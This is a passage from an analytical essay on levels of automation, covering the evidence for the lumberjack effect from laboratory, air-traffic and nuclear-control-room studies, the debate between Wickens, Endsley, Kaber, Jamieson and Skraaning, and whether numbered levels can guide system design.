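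How much China has invested is uncertain. Liu, Qin and Ding (2024), in *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China’s Road Connectivity Plan*, a report for the business news group Caixin, cite an industry estimate that public investment could pass 600 billion yuan by the end of 2024. They also report that equipping one intersection can cost more than 1 million yuan, including software and maintenance. At 1 million yuan each, 600 billion yuan would equip 600,000 intersections. But 郭倩 (2026), in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*, a Chinese newspaper report of a ministry briefing, gives a total of just over 60,000 sets of devices in the pilot cities in July 2026, serving more than 100,000 vehicles. Either much of the money was never spent or it went on something other than roadside equipment. An employee of a semiconductor company told Liu and colleagues that some projects used cheap chips and switched the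 systems on only for official inspections.

Carmakers have mostly not equipped their cars to communicate with the roads. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), a market analysis, counts fewer than 30 mass-production models that can do so and estimates that about 4 per cent of vehicles had the equipment in 2025. By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver assistance. The two percentages may not cover the same set of cars, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

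The reasons Liu and colleagues report for favouring in-car technology over connected roads have little to do with numbered levels. Carmakers compete on driving features and want the intelligence inside the product they sell. They worry about who would be liable if a car crashed while relying on data from the road, and some experts doubt that the data would arrive fast enough at a busy intersection. Connected cars and equipped roads are also of little use until both are common, whereas carmakers can sell better cameras without waiting for local governments to equip roads.

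This commercial explanation fits the other cases better than the levels do. It accounts for Waymo's maps, which a company can make for itself, and for railways, where an operator can improve the track and benefit directly. It also fits the dates, because Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, five years before SAE published its levels. The levels can't have set that project's direction, but they may have reinforced it later, for instance by giving investors a simple measure of progress that ignored the road. Researchers could test this by checking whether grant programmes or investors rewarded companies for promising a higher level, and whether projects on connected roads lost funding as a result.

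Governments can also use the levels to push spending the other way. TechInsights expects the share of connected vehicles in China to reach about 25 per cent by 2030, but only if the government tightens its requirements, especially for cars at Level 3 and above. Under such a rule, carmakers that build cars at the higher levels would have to connect them to the road.

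## Whether the level predicts how well people perform

A designer choosing between two levels of automation needs to know how each would affect the people using the system. Researchers usually look at performance, workload (how much mental effort the job takes) and situation awareness. The level gives the designer a reason to prefer one system to another only if it predicts these results.

Automation that works and automation that has just failed place different demands on people, so the designer has to consider both. Suppose a higher level brings a gain *G* each time the automation works and a loss *L* each time it fails, and it fails with probability *q*. The higher level is better if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. With a gain of 1 second and a loss of 12, for example, it is better only if the automation fails less than once in 13 uses. The designer therefore needs to know how large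 *G* and *L* are, not just that one is a gain and the other a loss.

### The lumberjack effect

The most influential prediction concerns the degree of automation, a combined measure of how many of a task's four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) a machine performs and how far it performs each one. One system has a higher degree than another if it automates the same stage further, automates a later stage, or both. A medical system that recommends a treatment therefore has a higher degree than an otherwise similar one that stops at a diagnosis. But the rules don't rank a machine that fully automates the diagnosis against one that helps a little with the choice of treatment, so systems, like the cockpit configurations, form only a partial order.

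Christopher Wickens and his colleagues predict that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situation awareness gets worse and people cope less well when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient's body. Surgeons using a more automated version would be expected to work faster and more accurately while it functions, but to perform worse if it fails than surgeons who had less help.

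The proposed explanation is that people who do less of a task pay less attention to it. The experiment in *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* found some support for this. When the automation was unreliable, people using the higher levels took significantly longer to detect upcoming collisions than people whose automation only gathered information. Their weaker awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations partly explained the delay.

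### Thirty students and ten levels

Endsley and Kaber tested their own ten-level scale in the 1990s. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the task. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre of a screen, and 30 university students had to eliminate them before they reached it. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that got through. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy.

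Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

Even in routine operation, the best level depended on what the designer wanted to achieve. Students dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helps carry out actions but the person still forms the strategy. They dealt with fewer at Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where the person and the computer generate options together. Whether the person or the computer then selected the option made no significant difference. The most boxes got through under manual control, and fewer got through as the level rose.

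The results after a failure partly fit the lumberjack effect. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people benefited most in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover when the computer failed. Situation awareness did not fit the effect, because it was higher when the computer took over selecting options. Workload was also lower in that case.

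A steady trend would have been surprising, because three of the scale's nine steps up give some work back to the person. The person regains a share of carrying out actions from Level 3 to Level 4, sole charge of selecting an option from Level 6 to Level 7, and a share of generating options from Level 7 to Level 8. Knowing which functions the computer performed was more useful in this experiment than knowing the level.

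### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked them by each result, such as performance or workload. On each result, two conditions tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them.

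To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of conditions, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they show no overall tendency either way. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees, and people do best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Two of the three pairs then agree and one is tied, which gives a tau of 0.82. The averages across experiments were:

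| Result | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is uneven. The tests were one-sided, which is defensible for a prediction made in advance, but only the improvement in routine performance would meet the usual 5 per cent standard in two-sided tests. Results also varied between experiments. Of the nine that measured performance after a failure, five had a negative tau, three were at or close to zero, and one was positive.

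The meta-analysis gives a tau of +0.80 for workload in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which looks odd. It means that workload tended to rise with the level of automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported in their abstract that workload was lower when the computer selected the options, which it does mainly at the top of their scale. If the sign is a mistake, correcting it would move the average for workload from −0.24 to about −0.38 and strengthen the case for the prediction.

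Designers could most easily use the finding about the step from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments whose conditions fell on both sides of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers' explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep up with the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern. They also rejected the advice that medium levels are best, because each increase in degree seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk.

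The figure of −0.90 is based on less evidence than it seems. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure, and their taus were −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who both worked on the meta-analysis, had also worked on both of these experiments. The advice may well be right, but other laboratories needed to test it.

Kendall's tau also leaves out the size of an effect. If an experiment compares only two degrees, tau must be 1, 0 or −1, so a delay of half a second counts as much as one of half a minute, provided both are significant. The meta-analysis therefore gives a designer the likely signs of *G* and *L* but not their sizes, which are needed to choose a level.

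### Professionals at work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, challenged the meta-analysis in 2018. They also argue more broadly against using levels in design, but here they objected to the evidence, pointing out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. The main results they extracted from those four are below. A dash means the table has no value for that result.

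| Participants | Routine performance | After a failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, which was not their speciality (2009) | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several unmanned aircraft in a futuristic scenario (2007) | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
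| Airline pilots in a full simulator (2001) | +1 | – | – | – |

Most of the values are zero, and of the other two, one is positive and one is negative. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the prediction in complex work, although it might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

But a zero in this table means only that an experiment found no significant difference, not that the degree of automation has no effect. Endsley later noted that the 2009 experiment had only six participants and the 2007 experiment only three in each condition. Experiments this small would detect only very large effects. She also found non-significant trends in the predicted direction in three of the experiments, with *p*-values of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14. None of these trends is good evidence by itself, but they make it hard to treat the zeros as a refutation of the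 prediction.

The gaps in the table matter more. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers compared degrees of automation after a failure, so the meta-analysis provided almost no evidence on how professionals recover. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators was an obvious drawback.

### A stuck valve in the control room

Better evidence comes from nuclear simulators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed two experiments from 2002 on computerised procedures, which guide operators through a sequence of checks and actions and can carry out some of the steps.

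In the first experiment, in a French simulator, people performed routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (*F*(2,10) = 6.80, *p* < 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. This is weak evidence that automation helps in control rooms without doing harm. The participants were mostly engineers, according to an earlier slide, although the summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. They also worked alone, not in crews, and didn't have to use the computerised procedures. The degrees of freedom suggest that there were only six participants.

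The second experiment was closer to real work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Each of the eight three-person crews worked under four conditions, one with manual procedures and three with increasing degrees of automation.

Each run began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the larger relief valves closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut it off with a separate block valve. Another disturbance then triggered the relief system, which operated again later when the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

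Crews' measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the effect was large (partial eta-squared = 0.30, or roughly 30 per cent of the variation once differences between participants are set aside). Under the lumberjack effect, it should have fallen, and crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse. But the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response time or performance in handling the failure.

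With more automation, the operators scored higher for awareness and handled the valve about equally well, but their own ratings were less favourable. They reported poorer cooperation with the system (*F*(3,63) = 14.69, effect size 0.41) and more trouble with being out of the loop, which means losing touch with a process because a machine controls it (*F*(3,63) = 5.12, effect size 0.20).

### The dispute over the test

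Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of their prediction. Much of the argument is about the awareness score. At the end of each run, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a run, operators might have worked out what had confused them earlier.

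Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the valve problem came up repeatedly, so operators had to keep their understanding of it up to date during the run. They also pointed out that nobody has a well-validated measure of situation awareness for process control, and that the meta-analysis itself included indirect measures, such as failing to notice the automation's mistakes. These replies are reasonable, but judging what is important is still different from knowing what is happening. The experiment is poor evidence that automation made crews more aware at the critical moment, though it also gives no sign that automation made them less aware.

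Another objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection more convincingly. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They could have missed a smaller effect, but it would also matter less to a designer.

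Wickens and colleagues also complain that the experiment did not compare routine performance with performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that they had no measure of routine performance, although their 2018 table listed the experiment's result under that heading. Without one, they could not test the whole trade-off, but they could still test whether people with more automation handle failures worse, the part that would worry a safety engineer most.

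The operators' poor ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning give them. Experienced operators can sense, before anything goes wrong, that a design leaves them little margin. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the lumberjack effect makes no prediction about how operators feel, and that unfamiliar automation might explain the ratings. They may be right, but the operators' discomfort is still a reason to test the same system in more demanding scenarios.

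### What counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection, which led to a wider debate, was that a valve failed in the simulator while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that shuts down or recommends a wrong step. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated aid might help more.

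Jamieson and Skraaning saw the event differently. The stuck valve meant that the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automation could not continue and the crew had to take over. It made little difference to the crew whether the fault lay in the software or in the equipment it relied on. Endsley supports the lumberjack effect and agrees with Wickens and colleagues on their other four objections, but she sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one. She considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures.

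Skraaning and Jamieson then proposed a classification of automation failures, which a journal published in 2024 with 15 commentaries. They distinguish the following kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary | A program error or loss of power stops one automatic function |
| Systemic | A faulty sensor feeds wrong data to automation that otherwise works as designed |
| Breakdown in interaction | The automation enters a mode that the operator doesn't know about |

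They argued that experimenters rely too much on sudden, unexplained losses of function, whereas aviation accidents often involve more complicated failures. Researchers who applied the classification to driving experiments found a different imbalance. Most of the experiments examined breakdowns in interaction, and only two examined systemic failures.

Endsley criticised the classification for mixing causes with effects. For instance, it counts switching automation off by accident as a human slip, although a badly designed control may have caused the slip. She also pointed out that nobody had shown people respond differently to each kind of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this and said they were running simulator experiments to find out. The answer matters for the lumberjack effect, because if recovery depends mainly on the kind of failure, a designer can't predict it from the degree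 of automation alone.

Endsley argues more broadly that more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely but not certain, so a few experiments that find no lumberjack effect can't refute it. She also cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and found problems of awareness or being out of the loop in 58 per cent of them. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of what automation is doing, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list doesn't include uneventful flights or compare crews who had more automation with crews who had less.

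Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the prediction, as its supporters have stated it, applies to automation in general. They think supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic work or restate it with conditions. This seems fair, because a probabilistic effect can be tested only if its supporters say how large it should be and where it should appear. Endsley has partly done this by naming conditions that could weaken the effect, including displays that show clearly how the automation works and the absence of competing tasks.

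### Twelve seconds

A newer and larger experiment supports part of the prediction. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether each pair would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Each student faced 30 conflicts over an hour and a half, and the automation missed six of them.

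Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but they resolved about the same proportion. The reduction in their workload was not statistically significant. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well the students detected conflicts when the automation worked. Their study therefore gives an estimate of *L*, at least for response time, but not of *G*.

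Twelve seconds could be critical when two aircraft are converging, but the degree of automation was a poor guide to how quickly any one person would react. The effect size was 0.46 standard deviations. If average response times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student using the lower degree of automation would be faster than one using the higher degree only about 63 per cent of the time. Differences between one failure and another for the same student accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in response times. When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75.

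The automation in the experiment also failed often, on one conflict in five. People often miss an automated system's first failure and do better with later ones, so a student who has already seen several is not in the same position as an operator whose equipment has worked for years. The delay could be longer in a real workplace, where a failure is more surprising, or shorter, because professionals know the task better.

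### Where the prediction holds

The evidence that the level predicts performance is strongest for students doing fairly simple laboratory tasks. More automation usually improves their routine performance, but they tend to recover more slowly from a failure if the automation was choosing or carrying out actions. Even in the laboratory, the effects on workload and situation awareness vary between experiments. Few studies have tested whether professionals in realistic simulators also recover more slowly, and there is little support for that prediction. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence on complex simulations ambiguous.

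Other researchers often cite the 2014 meta-analysis without mentioning that most of its participants were students. For example, Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, cites it when reporting that research on levels "shows clear trade-offs".

The prediction is hard to apply to a whole plant because researchers first have to determine how automated the plant is. For a 1998 simulator study, experts sorted six nuclear scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from technical records, such as how many controllers and protective systems were active and for how long. They could not match the experts' judgement, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. Researchers can't test whether people perform worse in more automated scenarios unless they agree on which scenarios those are.

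The prediction about failures applies to cars only up to Level 3, because nobody on board has to take over at Level 4. It implies that Level 3 users should recover more slowly than Level 2 drivers, which fits Inagaki's concern about handovers. But Level 3 users are free to look away from the road, so a slower takeover could be due to that as much as to the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison of students with professionals has a similar weakness. The professionals were more expert, but they also worked in more realistic simulators, on harder tasks and often in smaller experiments. Any of these differences could explain why the effect did not appear. To separate them, researchers could give novices and licensed operators the same task, with the same degrees of automation and the same failures. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, already collects data from both groups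 on nuclear tasks, so this looks feasible.

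## Whether levels can guide system design

Even if researchers knew exactly how each level of automation affects performance, an engineer planning a control room would still have to decide what the operators see and when they can step in. How much a levels taxonomy helps depends on what the engineer wants from it. People use levels in at least four ways:

| Use | Question | What the levels have to provide |
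|---|---|---|
| Describing a system | How do the person and the machine divide the work here? | Definitions clear enough for two people to assign the same level |
| Communicating about it | How can I tell someone else? | A label from which the other person draws the right conclusions |
| Choosing between designs | Which of these should we build? | A reason to expect better results from one level than from another |
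| Generating a design | What could we build, and how would it work? | Options worth considering, with enough detail to build them |

Levels of automation can succeed at one use and fail at another. They may describe systems well even if they don't generate designs, and engineers may find the labels handy in meetings even if the levels don't help with design.

### Describing systems and talking about them

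Levels describe systems reasonably well. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applies the ten-level list of 2000 to software that helps people explore data through charts and can take the initiative itself. It found systems at only five of the ten levels. The most automated systems acted on their own and then informed the person, and researchers had explored the higher levels less than those at which the software offers suggestions. Someone looking for designs that few people have tried could start with the empty or less explored levels.

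One of the tools, Dupo, helps people adapt charts to different screens. It offers several alternative designs, but a simpler module recommends a single change as a possible next step, so the tool has two levels at once. Assigning a level to each function avoids any difficulty in describing it. Assigning levels is harder in the process industries, where Jamieson and Skraaning regard any single level for a plant's combination of automatic devices as speculative.

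Communication is more demanding, because the listener has to draw the right conclusion. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board that critics of levels often cite, found that the armed services, and even groups within a single service, had spent significant time and money defining autonomy. Their competing definitions confused developers, buyers, operators and commanders.

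The report describes Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given time during a mission. A drone crew, for instance, could say that route planning is at Level 4 before take-off and Level 7 in flight. The crew would know which scale and function the speaker meant. Someone who reads about "a Level 4 drone" in a newspaper knows neither, so levels work much better as shorthand within a team than as labels for outsiders.

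### Sheridan's doubts and the procedure of 2000

Sheridan says he did not mean his scale as a design method. In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he writes that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale came with no guidance on using it in system design, and he replies that the original paper was not meant to give any.

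Sheridan went further in 2018, in one of the commentaries that the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published with an article on levels by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 scale. Stayton and Stilgoe took their quotation about "the difficulty, even impossibility" of making taxonomies useful for design from this commentary. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes another passage, in which Sheridan argues that a science of function allocation for system design may be unachievable. He expected the overall design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

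Yet in 2000 Sheridan had helped to write a procedure for choosing levels. In that paper Parasuraman and colleagues offered "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The designer works through these steps:

1. Assign each function to one of the paper's four stages, from acquiring information to acting.
2. For each stage, consider the range of levels between manual and fully automatic.
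3. Judge how each level would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency (trusting the machine so much that they stop checking it) and skills. This narrows the range.
4. Narrow it further with secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do.
5. Repeat the evaluation until the levels no longer need to change.

At step 3, the designer of a tool that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart might reject a fully manual system because the workload would be too high in busy airspace. The designer might also reject a system that resolves conflicts without telling the controller, because nobody would notice its mistakes. Several levels remain, and the designer needs numbers for step 4.

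The 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found after missed conflicts is one such number. Since their automation missed one conflict in five, it would have to save about 3 seconds on each of the other four to make up for the lost time. If it missed only one in a thousand, saving about a hundredth of a second on each of the others would be enough. But a second lost while two aircraft converge matters more than a second saved in routine work, so the designer has to decide how much more.

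The procedure puts sensible questions in a sensible order. It doesn't specify how to weigh a lower workload against poorer awareness, so two careful designers could follow it and choose different levels. Jamieson and Skraaning also quote Price's 1985 warning that methods of function allocation depended on large quantities of data about human performance, calibrated to each new design, and that such data would probably never exist. More than thirty years later, they thought the prediction had held up.

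The criteria can also be revised. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes that designers count the human capability produced or preserved by a division of work among its outcomes. Loss of skill was already a criterion in 2000, but the newer proposal separates capability from authority. A person may detect an error but lack permission to override the system, or have permission but lack the competence to use it. Level 6 on the ten-level list gives a person a limited time to veto the computer's action, but it does not specify whether the person is competent to use that veto.

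The procedure is difficult to reconcile with Sheridan's later remarks. Part of the conflict disappears because his comment about intentions concerned the 1978 scale, before he and his colleagues added stages and criteria. Jamieson and Skraaning also mention his 2000 comparison with a bridge builder, who has to start from subjective intuitions before objective tools become useful. Still, a choice that depends mostly on experience and trial and error has no objective basis in the usual sense. Sheridan seems to have come to expect less from such procedures than he did in the 2000 paper.

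### Where a robot puts its feet

The argument that levels can't guide design in detail has two premises:

1. To guide the details of a design, a tool has to represent the person, the machine, the work and the relations between them.
2. A level represents mainly what the machine does at one moment.
3. So a level can't guide the details of a design.

Matthew Johnson and colleagues tested levels on a footstep planner, software that works out where a walking robot should put its feet. They considered Levels 3, 4, 5 and 8 of the ten-level list and found that each left the interaction between operator and planner open. The questions in the right-hand column below are examples of what a designer would still have to answer:

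| Level | What it specifies | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The planner narrows the possible paths to a few | Can the operator see why it rejected the others, or combine parts of two paths? |
| 4 | The planner suggests one path | Can the operator move a single footstep, or only accept or reject the whole path? |
| 5 | The robot walks the path if the operator approves | Does approval cover the whole walk or only the next step, and can the operator stop the robot halfway? |
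| 8 | The robot walks and reports only if the operator asks | What would prompt the operator to ask, and could the answer arrive in time? |

Two planners at Level 4 could therefore be very different to use. Suppose one shows its planned footsteps on a camera image and lets the operator move any of them, while the other shows only that it has found a path. If the operator sees a loose block on the path, they can make one small correction to the first planner's path. With the second planner, they have to reject the whole path and hope for a better one, or steer the robot by hand.

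Dragging a footstep also reverses the roles in the ten-level list, where the computer proposes and the person approves or vetoes. Here the person proposes a change, and the planner can check whether the robot would keep its balance. Fitts and his colleagues suggested in 1951 that machines could monitor people, but the list has no level for this.

Nuclear control rooms raise similar questions on a larger scale. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with a single agent in charge of the rest. They also had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

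*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes the view of Miller, another contributor to the 2018 debate. Miller accepts that dividing automation into discrete levels can reveal some causal links between features of the automation and human performance, but thinks it loses the detail needed to design the interaction. Miller wanted designers to consider how people and machines negotiate who does a task, which requires each to have some understanding of how the other sees the work. An operator who drags a footstep is negotiating in this sense, and the planner can respond well only if it can infer what the operator was trying to avoid.

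The argument is sound if one reads its first premise narrowly. Engineers often use tools that represent only part of a system. A floor plan doesn't show the wiring, but an architect can still use it to decide where the rooms go. A level could likewise help early on, when the team decides whether the operator or the planner has the final say. The second premise fits the shortened list of 2000 better than the table of 1978, whose columns and arrows also showed what the person did. But even the full table covers only one decision step, and a walk over rubble involves many interdependent steps. The argument therefore shows that levels are not enough for detailed design, but not that designers should never use them.

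### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using numbered levels of automation. Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded and concluded that they were not particularly helpful for design. It objected mainly to planners turning the levels into a roadmap. A programme that follows such a roadmap tries to give the machine the next level's functions, when it should be looking for the combination of people and machines that does the job best. Extra staff then have to fill the gaps between what the machine can do and what the mission needs.

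The task force also denied that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission. Some functions may need a person while the computer handles others at the same moment, and the division can change from one minute to the next. In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine a system from three sides. They should consider everyone who works with it, from the operator of a single vehicle or sensor to the team leader and the mission commander. They should go through the mission from start to finish, because take-off, the main task and the return offer different opportunities for automation. And they should make five trade-offs explicit:

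| What the designer has to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The best results in expected situations against the ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Efficient use of a plan against checking whether it still applies | People get locked into the wrong plan |
| Central control against action by separate units | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A local view against a view of the whole | There is too much data, and decisions slow down |
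| Short-term goals against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

Drone patrols illustrate the first trade-off. Planners expected to run about 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85 around-the-clock patrols. The task force reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. If every patrol needed that many, the staff would have grown from 3,400 to 14,450. The aircraft could have stayed at the same level of automation throughout, so a designer who looked only at the level would have missed the increase in staff.

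The framework prompts designers to consider who else a decision affects and what happens later in the mission, but it doesn't specify how to divide the work. The task force called the framework a candidate for the department to refine, and it shows signs of haste. For example, the explanations of two trade-offs, "impact" and "perspectives", are swapped between the report's list and its table. The report also criticises discrete levels, yet describes autonomy as a continuum that starts from complete human control, which is still a single scale. It says that roadmaps based on levels led to brittle designs, but doesn't compare programmes that used levels with those that didn't. The advice to stop using levels as milestones is well argued, though the evidence for dropping them altogether is weaker.

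The task force thought the services were making too little use of proven automated functions, including take-off and landing, but it objected to measuring progress by the machine's level.

### Drilling engineers try the levels

In September 2014 Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, spoke at a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop on automated drilling. He went through Endsley and Kaber's levels and Sheridan and Verplank's, and said that the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea of levels over its previous five or six meetings. He then asked whether anyone in the room was finding it useful, and nobody said yes.

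Jamieson, who was there, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the technical section considered the levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

The engineers' verdict is worth more than a passing complaint because they had a system to build, had spent several meetings on the idea, and had no obvious stake in an academic dispute. But it comes from one workshop and is reported by Jamieson, a leading critic of levels. Some people there may have had no opinion, or may not have wanted to contradict the speaker. Jamieson and Skraaning don't say which design decisions the engineers had tried to make with the levels, so we can't tell whether the levels failed at choosing a design, at generating one, or at both. The verdict is consistent with the experience of the airlines that gave up rigid levels in the cockpit.

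### Finer levels, trade-offs and other variables

According to EE World, Kaber's 2018 article mentions criticisms that some levels should never be used, that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they don't address the right design question. In response, he proposed that researchers describe each level in more detail by setting out how its division of tasks affects performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

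Kaber tried this on the SAE levels. His Level 3 gives the person more to do than SAE's does, especially in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. A designer could look up the level, see what the driver is likely to miss, and add a display or an alarm. But somebody first has to measure what drivers miss. Kaber accepts that descriptions which can't be connected to observed performance "have little import" for design, a line that Jamieson and Skraaning quote against him.

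Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would make the predictions more accurate. They also expect that researchers who refine the levels will end up describing individual cases, with no general predictions. A diagram in Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* helps show the scale of the problem. It lists five functions (including object recognition, guidance and targeting) and five degrees of autonomy, from manual to full. If each function can have any of the five degrees, there are 3,125 (5⁵) combinations. No laboratory could test them all, and a result for one might not apply to another that differs in a single function.

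Kaber's more practical argument, as Jamieson and Skraaning report it, is that levels are handy and that researchers should hesitate to discard their best available advice before they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictive value isn't handy, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a faulty one. They overstate how long researchers have had to show that levels work. They count 65 years from the Fitts list, but the first well-known numbered scale was only forty years old in 2018. Their reply is convincing where an engineer wants a forecast, especially for equipment that could injure people. It matters less to a team that wants to list its options quickly and will test them anyway.

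In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the levels as a source of trade-offs and argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model behind the lumberjack effect can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Kaber recommends the approach for early decisions about who does what, considering how people would cope if the automation failed. A team about to automate the choice of an action could use it as a reminder to plan for wrong choices by the automation. The mixed evidence from professionals doesn't undermine that use, because a reminder can be worthwhile even when nobody can predict the size of the effect.

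Endsley treats the level as one design choice among several. Her diagram also allows the level for a task to change over time as needed, which answers the Defense Science Board's objection to fixing one level for a mission. In Kaber's summary, she considers levels useful but wants a model that covers more of what a designer has to decide, including the interface. The level of a footstep planner would then be one line in a specification that also covers what the operator can see and change. Endsley's position is easier to defend than Kaber's because it doesn't require the levels to predict performance by themselves. She also concedes a good deal to the critics, since most of the design work involves decisions other than the level.

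Missy Cummings, another contributor to the debate, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, by Kaber's account. John Lee, quoted in EE World, thought that considering several perspectives might help designers more than fine-tuning the single perspective of "who does what". *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber's article but calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies, and field research.

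By 2019 Kaber himself had fitted levels into a longer sequence of methods:

| Phase | Methods based on levels or degrees of automation | Some of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Existing levels, to list feasible divisions of work and project their results; Wickens's trade-offs | Endsley's broader model; Cummings's analysis of what expertise the automation has |
| Detailed design | Kaber's more detailed levels; Wickens's trade-offs again, to plan for failures | Lee's analysis of the networks that people and machines belong to |
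| Testing | None | Miller's work on negotiating tasks; studies of prototypes |
| Operation | None, though the results can improve the detailed levels for later designs | Observation of the shortcuts that people develop |

Kaber presents the sequence as recommendations and doesn't report a project that followed it, so nobody can yet say whether the methods fit together as well in practice as they do on paper. Even Kaber, a leading defender of levels, leaves them out of the testing phase, where a team finds out how people use the system.

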